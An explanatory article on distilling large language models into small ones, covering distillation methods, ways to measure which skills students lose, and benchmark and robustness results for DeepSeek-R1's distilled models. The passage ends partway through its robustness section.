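# Which skills survive when frontier language models are distilled into small ones

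## What distillation does

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. With language models, the teacher is usually large and expensive to run, and the student is small and cheap. Developers like the method because it produces cheap models with good test scores at a modest training cost. A student often comes close to its teacher on headline benchmarks, the public tests whose scores developers quote when they release a model, but it is much less clear whether it comes equally close in everything else. A small model might match its teacher on competition mathematics and still recall far fewer obscure facts, or fail partway through a programming task that takes hundreds of steps.

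### Tokens, parameters and training stages

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, one token is drawn, and the process repeats. Google's Gemma 3 models have a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). A model computes the probabilities from the text so far using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training.

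In pretraining, the model gains most of its general knowledge by learning to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning on examples trains it the same way on a much smaller set of good answers to the kinds of request it will face. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task, a checker or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

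Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the weights into many blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory such a model needs, while the number active for each token largely determines how much computation it does. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lists 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for the larger model, Pro, and 284 billion total and 13 billion active for the smaller, Flash. Neither number alone measures ability. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, a model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters scores 81.4 on the general-knowledge test MMLU straight after pretraining, and a conventional 14-billion-parameter model, which uses all its weights for every token, scores 81.1.

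### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The classical form of distillation works on any passage of text. The developer runs the teacher over the passage and records, at each position, the probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens. The student processes the same passage, and training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $q(a)$ for the teacher's probability of token $a$ and $p(a)$ for the student's, it is

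$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a)\,\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into a", and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Next token | Teacher $q$ | Student $p$ | $q \ln(q/p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.236 |
| mug | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| bowl | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.110 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.126 |

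A training step on this position raises the student's score for "cup", lowers its score for "bowl" by the same amount and leaves its score for "mug" unchanged. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the loss in a different form, $-\sum_a q(a)\ln p(a)$. The two forms differ by a quantity that depends only on the teacher, so minimizing one minimizes the other.

With this method, the student learns the teacher's whole ranking of alternatives at every position, including tokens that don't appear in the text. It learns, for example, that "mug" is a fair second choice where the passage says "cup". Handling 262,000 probabilities for each token of a training run takes a lot of computing resources, so for Gemma 3 Google sampled 256 per token, favoring tokens to which the teacher gave higher probabilities, then set the rest to zero and rescaled the sampled ones. The method also requires access to the teacher's probabilities,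 which a model's owner has but an outside customer usually lacks.

### Training on the teacher's text

A developer without that access can have the teacher write answers and then fine-tune the student on them as if they were ordinary examples. DeepSeek made the small students of its R1 reasoning model this way. In the tea example, the teacher will write "cup" about seven times in ten. When it does, the loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69, regardless of the probabilities the teacher gave "mug" and "bowl". *On-Policy Distillation*, an account by the AI company Thinking Machines of its experiments, points out that the average loss over many samples is the same as with probability matching. But the student gets the information much more slowly, because an alternative that the teacher would choose once in a thousand times will rarely turn up in a few samples.

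Thinking Machines also cites earlier work in which students learned a teacher's style and confidence but not its factual accuracy. Another weakness is that the student trains only on text the teacher wrote, so when it makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a situation its training did not cover. These errors can build up over a long answer.

### On-policy distillation

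On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write. The teacher then reads the student's text and scores each token by comparing its own probability for that token with the student's:

$$r = \ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

If the student writes "cup", the score is $\ln(0.7/0.5)$, or +0.34, and training makes "cup" more likely. "Mug" scores zero. "Bowl" scores −1.10 and becomes less likely. The average score over the student's own choices is −0.16. This is the negative of the reverse KL, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is the KL divergence with the two models swapped.

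Thinking Machines compares three ways of training a model to learning chess. Training on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games reach positions a novice never sees. Reinforcement learning is like playing alone and hearing only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade every move of the novice's own game.

The swap matters for a student too small to copy everything. The ordinary KL penalizes a student for giving low probability to things the teacher does, while the reverse KL penalizes it for doing things the teacher would not. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a teacher whose probability distribution has two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. The ordinary KL makes the student spread across both peaks and the gap between them, while the reverse KL makes it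 settle on one peak and drop the other.

On-policy scores are also a poor way to teach entirely new material. Song and Zheng explain that a negative score on "bowl" makes "bowl" less likely without indicating a better word, and that a good token the student almost never writes gets almost no direct correction. Thinking Machines ran into the same limit when it wanted a model to learn its internal documents. The student had no chance of producing the relevant facts at first, so the company trained it on the documents, then used on-policy distillation to shape its behavior. Comparing the full set of probabilities at each position removes part of the problem, when the developer has the resources to do it.

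A stronger teacher does not always help. Song and Zheng describe experiments on distillation during pretraining in which, for a fixed student and a fixed amount of training, better teachers improved the student up to a point and then made it worse. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that on-policy distillation succeeds only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student's earlier training did not supply.

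### Pruning and quantization

Distillation is one of several kinds of compression, which means making a model smaller or cheaper to run. Pruning removes weights from an existing model, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Both start from the large model's own weights, so they begin with everything it knows and may lose some of it. A distilled student normally has separate weights and learns from the teacher only what appears in the teacher's outputs.

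Quantizing the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks its weights from 54.0 gigabytes to 14.1 gigabytes. Google used distillation to produce the 4-bit version, training the quantized model for about 5,000 further steps to match the original's probabilities.

The same kind of repair works after other kinds of compression. *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026) compressed the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B and then applied on-policy distillation. On GSM8K, a test of school word problems, distillation raised the compressed model's score from 92.3 to 95.2 percent, above the original's 93.5. On the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition where the model's answers run to about 16,000 tokens, it raised the score from 34.2 to 48.6 percent, still below the original's 57.7. A reader who saw only the GSM8K result would miss this remaining loss.

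### How developers used distillation in 2025 and 2026

Distillation is still commonly used in the traditional way, to train a small student from a large teacher. Google used it in pretraining every Gemma 3 model, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. After pretraining, it distilled the models again from a large instruction-tuned teacher and added reinforcement learning.

The Qwen team distilled after pretraining, using Qwen3-32B and the flagship Qwen3-235B-A22B (235 billion total parameters, 22 billion active) as teachers. The students were five conventional models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They first trained on text the teachers had generated, then generated their own answers and were trained to bring their probabilities closer to a teacher's. On the 2024 AIME, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.3 percent, against 81.4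 for Qwen3-32B and 85.7 for the flagship.

On-policy distillation is attractive because it takes less computation than the alternatives. In Qwen's comparison, which Thinking Machines reproduces, a student trained only on teacher text scored 55.0 percent on that AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800. Thinking Machines then tried the method on Qwen3-8B's base model, and the score rose from 60 to 70 percent. It estimates that adding more teacher text instead would take 9 to 30 times as much computation, although the figure for that alternative is an extrapolation.

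By 2026 several developers were also using on-policy distillation for a purpose that has nothing to do with size. A model that goes through reinforcement learning on mathematics, then on code, then on conversation tends to lose some of the earlier skill at each stage. DeepSeek therefore trained separate specialists for V4, each in one domain, and merged more than ten of them into a single student. The loss is a weighted sum of reverse KL terms, one for each specialist $E_i$:

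$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\, D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_{E_i})$$

The student is meant to learn from whichever specialist suits the prompt. DeepSeek compared full sets of probabilities here because scoring only the sampled tokens made training noisy and often unstable.

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes a variant in which the teachers are earlier versions of the same model. Z.ai saved a copy at the end of each training stage. In a final stage, each copy scored the model's answers to prompts from the stage it came from. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage".

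The Hugging Face article *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) observes that the teachers in these merging recipes are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model. Merging is therefore not compression, and a developer's statement that it "used distillation" is weak evidence that a cheap model descends from an expensive one. Retention, the share of a teacher's performance that a student keeps, also means something quite different when the teacher is a specialist of equal size.

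### What the student already knew

Even when a small model is distilled from a large one, not all of its ability comes from the teacher. After pretraining and before the Qwen team's distillation stage, Qwen3-8B scored 56.7 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Qwen3-32B scored 65.5. The small model had reached 87 percent of the larger one's score without learning from it. For Gemma 3, the effects of pretraining and distillation can't be separated even roughly, because the teacher was already involved in pretraining.

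Outsiders often cannot tell whether a cheap model was distilled. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's training as similar to Gemma 3's, and its sections on training do not mention distillation. Hugging Face infers that Google probably used some, which is a reasonable guess. Gemma 4 has downloadable weights and a technical report, so there may be even less evidence about a commercial model available only as a service. A gap between a developer's expensive model and its cheap one is therefore evidence about small models in general, and only sometimes about distillation.

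### Why the missing skills matter

A developer with a limited number of chips can run more copies of a model at once if the model needs less computation. The two DeepSeek-V4 models, Pro and Flash, show roughly how large the saving can be, although DeepSeek pretrained them separately rather than shrinking Pro to make Flash. Pro uses 3.8 times as many active parameters per token. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek's estimates imply that Pro needs about 2.7 times as much computation per token as Flash. Flash also needs more reasoning tokens to get comparable results on reasoning tests, which reduces the saving.

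If the developer wants AI agents to do part of its own research, such as writing training code, running experiments and reading the results, it would gain a lot by replacing one expensive agent with several cheap ones, provided the cheap ones can do the work. DeepSeek reports that Flash matches Pro on several agent benchmarks but trails it on the more complex and difficult tasks. If machine-learning research consists mostly of tasks like those, three copies of the cheap model could be less useful than one copy of the expensive one.

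## How to compare losses across different skills

A developer who wants to replace one expensive agent with several cheap ones needs to know which skills the cheap model lacks, and how badly. Whether a student loses one skill faster than another depends on the measure, and reasonable measures can rank the same two skills in opposite orders. Suppose a student scores four points below its teacher on a mathematics test and twenty points below it on a test of long programming tasks. Programming lost more points, but the mathematics loss can be bigger by another measure if the mathematics scores are near the top of the scale and the programming scores are in the middle.

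Saying that one skill is lost "faster" than another is also slightly misleading, because most of the evidence compares one teacher with one student. In practice, "faster" means that one skill shows a larger loss at a single size. Showing that a skill declines more steeply as students get smaller would require a series of ever smaller students, which few developers publish.

### What a matching score proves

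Distillation papers usually compare the student with the teacher on one main test, and readers take a close match as a sign that the student has kept the ability behind the score. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls this the retention assumption. With $m$ for the main test, $T$ for the teacher and $S$ for the student, the assumption is that

$$m(S) \approx m(T) \;\Rightarrow\; c(S) \approx c(T)$$

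for every other ability $c$ that matters when people use the model. The implication does not hold. Two models can answer equally many questions correctly while failing on different ones, or while one of them is far more confident in its wrong answers. Training does not remove the problem, because it pushes the student toward the teacher only in the respects the developer records, and only on the inputs the developer chooses. Wang therefore describes distillation as a lossy projection. A shadow is a projection in the same sense, and many different solids cast the same shadow.

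Wang gives the name off-metric loss to a difference that the main test misses, and defines it as

$$\Delta_c(T,S;\mathcal{D}_c) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\big[\,d_c(\phi_c(T,x),\,\phi_c(S,x))\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a set of inputs on which the ability matters, $\phi_c$ is a measurable property of a model's behavior on an input $x$, $d_c$ measures the size of a difference, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the inputs. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, the inputs could be ambiguous questions, $\phi_c$ the model's confidence between 0 and 1, and $d_c$ the absolute difference. If the teacher's confidence on two such questions is 0.55 and 0.60, and the student's is 0.95 and 0.70, the differences are 0.40 and 0.10, and the off-metric loss is their average, 0.25.

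Wang sorts these losses into nine kinds.

| Kind of loss | What may look intact | What the student may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive distribution | Top answer | The teacher's probabilities for other answers |
| Representation | Outputs | Internal structure, such as attention patterns |
| Capability boundary | Average accuracy | Robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs |
| Privacy | Usefulness | Protection of private training data |
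| Calibration | Correct answers | Knowing when not to answer |
| Process | Final answer | Checking its work, recovering from its own errors |
| Grounding | Plausible text | Choosing and citing the right evidence |
| Safety boundary | Style of refusals | Refusing the right requests |
| Long tail | Common patterns | Rare kinds of output |

The last row is more about variety in generated data than recall of obscure facts, so the taxonomy does not quite cover everything a small model might lack.

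Wang's position paper contains no new experiments. Its logical point is sound, and it cites studies in which researchers found such mismatches, including several on robustness and one in which accuracy tests missed behavioral discrepancies of up to 62 percent in distilled code models. It does not establish how common or how large the losses are in general. An appendix sorts 50 works by the kind of evidence they offer, but Wang states that it is not a systematic meta-analysis. Many of the works do not compare a student with a teacher. For instance, a benchmark of excessive refusals gives researchers a reason to measure refusals after distillation, but it is not evidence that distillation harms refusal behavior.

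Wang wants each distillation paper to include a short Distillation Loss Statement. The developer would name the student's intended use, the main metric, the other teacher abilities that matter for that use, and the signals and difficult inputs used to preserve and check those abilities. The developer would also list the differences found and those nobody measured, explain which losses are acceptable, and state what users should conclude. For the compressed Qwen3-8B, the statement would report the AIME result beside the result on school word problems.

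Wang acknowledges that a student may diverge from its teacher by correcting the teacher's overconfidence, which is not a loss. The formula is unsigned, so it scores a correction the same as a failure. Wang also declines to set numerical thresholds, because a calibration error that is acceptable in a toy classifier may be unacceptable in a medical assistant. That is sensible for deployment, but it doesn't settle how to compare skills. Each ability has its own $d_c$ and its own units, so a loss of 0.25 in calibration can't be compared with a loss of 0.25 in robustness.

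### Score ratios and odds ratios

Ordinary test scores at least share a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a made-up teacher and student each take an easy test and a hard one. The odds of a correct answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 98 | 60 |
| Student's score | 94 | 40 |
| Score ratio, student to teacher | 0.96 | 0.67 |
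| Teacher's odds | 49 | 1.5 |
| Student's odds | 15.7 | 0.67 |
| Odds ratio, teacher to student | 3.1 | 2.25 |

The student kept 96 percent of the teacher's score on the easy skill and only 67 percent on the hard one, so the score ratio shows a larger loss on the hard skill. The odds ratio shows a larger loss on the easy skill. The student makes three times as many mistakes as the teacher on the easy test (6 in 100 instead of 2), but only one and a half times as many on the hard test.

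Which of these matters more depends on the use. Someone who assigns separate tasks and checks the results will care that the student finishes 40 of them instead of 60. For an agent working through a long chain of easy steps, the error rate matters more. If 50 steps must all succeed and mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes 36 percent of chains, and one at 94 percent finishes under 5 percent. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the true difference may be smaller, but a modest loss on an easy skill can still cause a large loss on a long task.

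The odds ratio also has a theoretical justification. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, to put 35 models on one scale. The method gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

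$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

The odds that model $i$ solves task $j$ are then $e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}$, where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. When the teacher and student attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels and the ratio of their odds is $e^{\theta_T-\theta_S}$. A constant odds ratio therefore corresponds to a constant difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point gap multiplies the odds by about three, so the student loses about 198 points on the easy test and 141 on the hard one.

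Fitting a scale this way cannot by itself reveal uneven losses, because it assumes that each model has a single level of ability across all skills. An evaluator has to fit each skill separately and then compare the gaps.

### Ceiling effects

When a test is so easy that scores bunch near the maximum, a real difference in ability produces only a small difference in score. This is called a ceiling effect. The table shows a student whose odds of answering correctly are always one third of its teacher's, so, measured by odds, it is equally far behind on every test.

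| Teacher's score | Student's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 57 | 23 |
| 98 | 94 | 4 |
| 99.5 | 98.5 | 1 |

A reader who looked only at the bottom rows would conclude that the student had kept nearly everything. Headline benchmarks often show similarly small gaps between models after a year or two. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), five models all score between 95 and 100 on three high-school mathematics contests. The same five models score from 42 to 80 on PortBench, a non-public test in which the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language.

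Odds ratios are still unreliable when a test is too easy. If the easy test has 100 questions and the teacher misses one more, its score falls from 98 to 97 and the odds ratio falls from 3.1 to 2.1. That is below the hard test's 2.25, so one question reverses the ranking. If one of the 100 questions has a wrong answer key and both models lose that point, removing the question raises the odds ratio from 3.1 to 5.2. GPT-5.5 scored 100 on one of the mathematics contests, so its odds were infinite and no ratio exists. Very hard tests have a similar problem, since scores of 3 and 1 also differ by only a few questions.

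### Three more measures

Other measures compare the student with something besides the teacher's current score, so they need more data. Suppose the student has 8 billion parameters and scored 86 on the easy test and 25 on the hard one before distillation, and 94 and 40 after. Models trained without a teacher score 92 and 35 at 14 billion parameters, and 96 and 45 at 32 billion. The best available models first reached 94 on the easy test 18 months ago and 40 on the hard test 6 months ago.

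| Measure | Easy test | Hard test | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score ratio | 0.96 | 0.67 | Hard |
| Odds ratio | 3.1 | 2.25 | Easy |
| Share of the original gap closed | 0.67 | 0.43 | Hard |
| Undistilled model with the same score | 21 billion | 21 billion | Neither |
| Lag behind the frontier | 18 months | 6 months | Easy |

The share of the gap closed is the student's improvement divided by the improvement it needed:

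$$\frac{S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}}}{T-S_{\text{before}}}$$

Distillation closed 8 of the 12 points of the original gap on the easy test and 15 of 35 on the hard test. Unlike the score ratio, the share of the gap closed separates what distillation contributed from what the student already knew. It becomes useless when the original gap is tiny. The compressed Qwen3-8B closed 61 percent of its gap on the AIME and 242 percent on the school word problems, where compression had lowered its score by only 1.2 points. The share also depends on whether the starting score comes from the raw pretrained model or one that has already had ordinary fine-tuning.

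A student's equivalent size is the size of a model trained without a teacher that gets the same score. In the example, both scores fall halfway between those of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which gives an equivalent size of about 21 billion parameters on a logarithmic scale. Developers can use this measure to convert a score into an amount of computation. It could also show that skills transfer unevenly, for example if a student reasoned like a model four times its size but recalled facts like a model of its own size. However, models to compare with are hard to find. The Gemma 3 family, for instance, contains no undistilled models.

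Lag is the time since a frontier model first reached the student's score. It measures losses on any test in months, but it depends on how fast frontier models improved on that test as well as on how weak the student is. In the example, the student is 20 points behind on the hard test, but the lag is short because frontier models improved on that test recently and quickly.

### Lag in practice

Evaluators have most often measured lag between open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models, which developers offer only as a service. These comparisons show how the measure behaves, but they do not measure distillation, because some of the open models are not students and the leading ones are not small.

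*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that, although the model didn't change. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lags longer.

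The measured lag between open and closed models depends on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the same data gave an average lag of six months.

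The choice of tests affected how far DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to lag behind closed models. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it was about level with closed models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its own tests in advance, including two that were not public, and estimated the lag at about eight months. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder on the public ones.

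Secrecy is probably not the whole explanation. V4 Pro also trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 32 percent to 46 on a set of security puzzles that CAISI describes as public. The size of a public–private gap also depends on the measure. CAISI's scores for the open model GLM-5.2 and two closed models on software tests illustrate this:

| | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (non-public) |
|---|---|---|
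| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Score ratio, GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Odds ratio, Opus 4.8 to GLM-5.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Score ratio, GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Odds ratio, GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

Compared with Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 looks much worse on the private test by score ratio, but equally far behind on both tests by odds ratio. Compared with GPT-5.5, it is much further behind on the private test by both measures, which is stronger evidence of a real difference.

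Lag also varies with the skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on 70 narrow security tasks and on long simulated attacks, one of them with 32 steps. The lag was about four months on the narrow tasks and almost seven on the long ones. This is consistent with long tasks suffering more, but AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it rests on few simulations. AISI also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular security skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of 6-7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 on a different index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

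In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for specific benchmarks.

### Sources of error

That kind of optimization is hard to distinguish from leakage, in which test questions appear in the training data. Leakage raises a score without improving the skill being tested. Distillation adds another way for answers to leak, because a teacher that has memorized them may reproduce them in the student's training text. Well-known mathematics and coding tests are the most exposed, so leakage would tend to make those skills look well preserved and exaggerate the relative loss of others.

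Changing the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and collects its answers, can shift scores by as much as the losses under study. CAISI reports that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, harness and token budget. Its scores on the mathematics contests were also 5 to 10 percent lower when it left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. For a model scoring 98.6, a five-point drop cuts the odds of a correct answer almost fivefold, more than the student's entire loss on the easy test above. Using one harness for every model removes some of this variation, but that harness may suit the teacher better than the student.

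Long tasks bring a further difficulty, since they are expensive to run and tests of them are therefore small. If a model solves a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Reported results for MLExpert, a small model trained for machine-learning engineering, cover 22 tasks. With that many tasks, a single run scoring 70 percent has a standard error of 9.8 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 51 to 89. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 14 points if the models' errors are independent. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 170 tasks. Repeated runs average out random variation in a model's result on each task, but not the variation that comes from which tasks are in the test. Comparing the models task by task on the same tasks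 helps with this second source of variation.

Ratios are also subject to this uncertainty. With 100 questions in each of the made-up tests, the 95 percent interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.6 to 16 on the easy test and from about 1.3 to 4 on the hard one. The second interval lies entirely within the first, so an evaluator could not tell from these results alone which skill had the larger odds ratio.

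## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models: test scores and robustness

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, along with six smaller models distilled from it. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, often checking its steps and starting again when one fails. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning six existing open models on 800,000 samples of R1's output. Four were from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two were from Meta's Llama family, with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the distilled models, although it noted that this could improve them substantially.

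DeepSeek ran the teacher and all six students on the same tests. Outside researchers later tried several of the students on inputs that are not in the standard tests.

### Scores on the standard tests

MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems much easier than the AIME's. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The table gives the percentage each model got right on a single attempt, with the student's score divided by the teacher's in parentheses.

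| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 (0.88) | 94.5 (0.97) | 65.2 (0.91) | 57.5 (0.87) |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 (0.91) | 94.3 (0.97) | 62.1 (0.87) | 57.2 (0.87) |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 (0.87) | 93.9 (0.97) | 59.1 (0.83) | 53.1 (0.81) |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 (0.63) | 89.1 (0.92) | 49.0 (0.69) | 39.6 (0.60) |
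| Qwen 7B | 55.5 (0.70) | 92.8 (0.95) | 49.1 (0.69) | 37.6 (0.57) |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 (0.36) | 83.9 (0.86) | 33.8 (0.47) | 16.9 (0.26) |

As a share of R1's score, every student's results were highest on MATH-500 and lowest on coding. For the 32-billion-parameter student, comparing the odds of a correct answer instead puts MATH-500 last. R1's odds are 2.2 times the student's on MATH-500 and about 1.5 times the student's on AIME, science and coding.

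As the student shrinks, performance on AIME, science and coding declines at a similar rate after the science scores are corrected for guessing, while performance on MATH-500, the easiest test, declines more slowly. Between the Qwen students with 32 and 1.5 billion parameters, the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of about 6.5 on both AIME and coding, and by a factor of 3.2 on both MATH-500 and GPQA, the science test. GPQA questions offer four choices, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. If a model guesses at random on every question it can't solve, the larger student solves 49 percent of the GPQA questions and the smaller one 12 percent, and the odds of solving a question fall by a factor of 7.4.

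The smallest student beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger general model, on the AIME mathematics test by 28.9 percent to 9.3, and DeepSeek drew attention to its mathematics results. Those results alone can mislead, because GPT-4o was still well ahead on science, by 49.9 percent to 33.8, and on coding, by 32.9 to 16.9.

On AIME, much of what the mid-sized students lost was reliability. DeepSeek also had each student answer every problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This raised the Qwen 7B student's score from 55.5 to 83.3 percent. Voting raised R1's score from 79.8 to 86.7 percent, so the student finished one problem behind its teacher on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it would not help much with a task such as designing an experiment.

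DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model scored 47.0 on AIME, 91.6 on MATH-500, 55.0 on GPQA and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench. The distilled model of the same size closed 78 percent of the gap between that model and R1 on AIME and 66 percent on coding, but only 47 percent on MATH-500 and 43 percent on GPQA. The science result may be weak because R1's written reasoning shows how to work through problems but contains relatively few of the facts that GPQA requires. The distilled Llama 70B model's three-point lead over the distilled Qwen 32B on GPQA fits this explanation, because a larger model can store more facts, but on a test of 198 questions that lead could also be chance.

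### Problems newer than the models

AIME 2024 problems were public before DeepSeek trained R1, so some may have leaked into the training data. The 2025 contest took place after the models' release. DeepSeek tested R1 on the 2025 problems, and Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested four of the distilled models on both years' problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Score ratio, 2024 | Score ratio, 2025 | Odds ratio, 2024 | Odds ratio, 2025 |
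|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 75 | | | | |
| Qwen 32B | 67.9 | 52.1 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Llama 8B | 42.9 | 27.1 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.4 | 38.3 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 30.4 | 21.7 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 9.0 | 10.8 |

R1 lost about 5 points on the new problems, and the three larger students lost 16 or 17. Every student was further behind its teacher in 2025 by both measures. This is consistent with the students' 2024 scores partly reflecting familiarity with the problems, but the evidence is thin. Each contest paper has 15 problems. DeepSeek's report links to only one of the two 2025 papers, so the two teams may not have used the same set. All 15 models that Li and Goyal tested also scored lower on the 2025 problems, which may have been harder, and that can widen the gap between a strong model and a weak one. Changing the numbers or wording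 of problems that both teacher and student already solve would help separate the two explanations, because the difficulty would stay about the same.

### Recovering from a distraction

Li and Goyal designed their main tests for a different situation, in which a model has to continue reasoning that contains text it did not write. They call this off-trajectory reasoning. An agent is in a similar situation whenever a tool returns a result.

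Li and Goyal's recoverability test starts with a problem that the model solves. They keep the opening part of its correct reasoning, then insert a passage of the same model's reasoning about an unrelated problem, introduced by a phrase such as "Wait. Let me think". The model continues from there, and to succeed it has to drop the passage and return to the original problem. The passage is a fifth of the length of the unrelated reasoning, and they insert it at five points, from the very beginning of the correct reasoning to 80 percent of the way through. The main mathematics figures cover 200 problems that all 15 models had solved eight times out of eight, so a model unaffected by the insertion would score close to 100 percent. The average was 74.9 percent on mathematics and 59.1 percent on a similar set of coding problems.

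| Model | Teacher | Mathematics benchmarks | Recoverability, mathematics | Recoverability, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 1.5B | R1 | 47.5 | 60.6 | 40.6 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | R1 | 64.6 | 73.5 | 54.5 |
| R1-Llama 8B | R1 | 54.1 | 81.4 | 56.1 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | R1 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 40.7 |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | QwQ-32B | 59.2 | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | QwQ-32B | 72.1 | 85.6 | 74.9 |
| QwQ-32B | none | 80.5 | 79.7 | 47.9 |
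| Qwen3-1.7B | larger Qwen3 models | 59.9 | 98.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | larger Qwen3 models | 79.1 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 81.0 | 71.8 | 46.8 |

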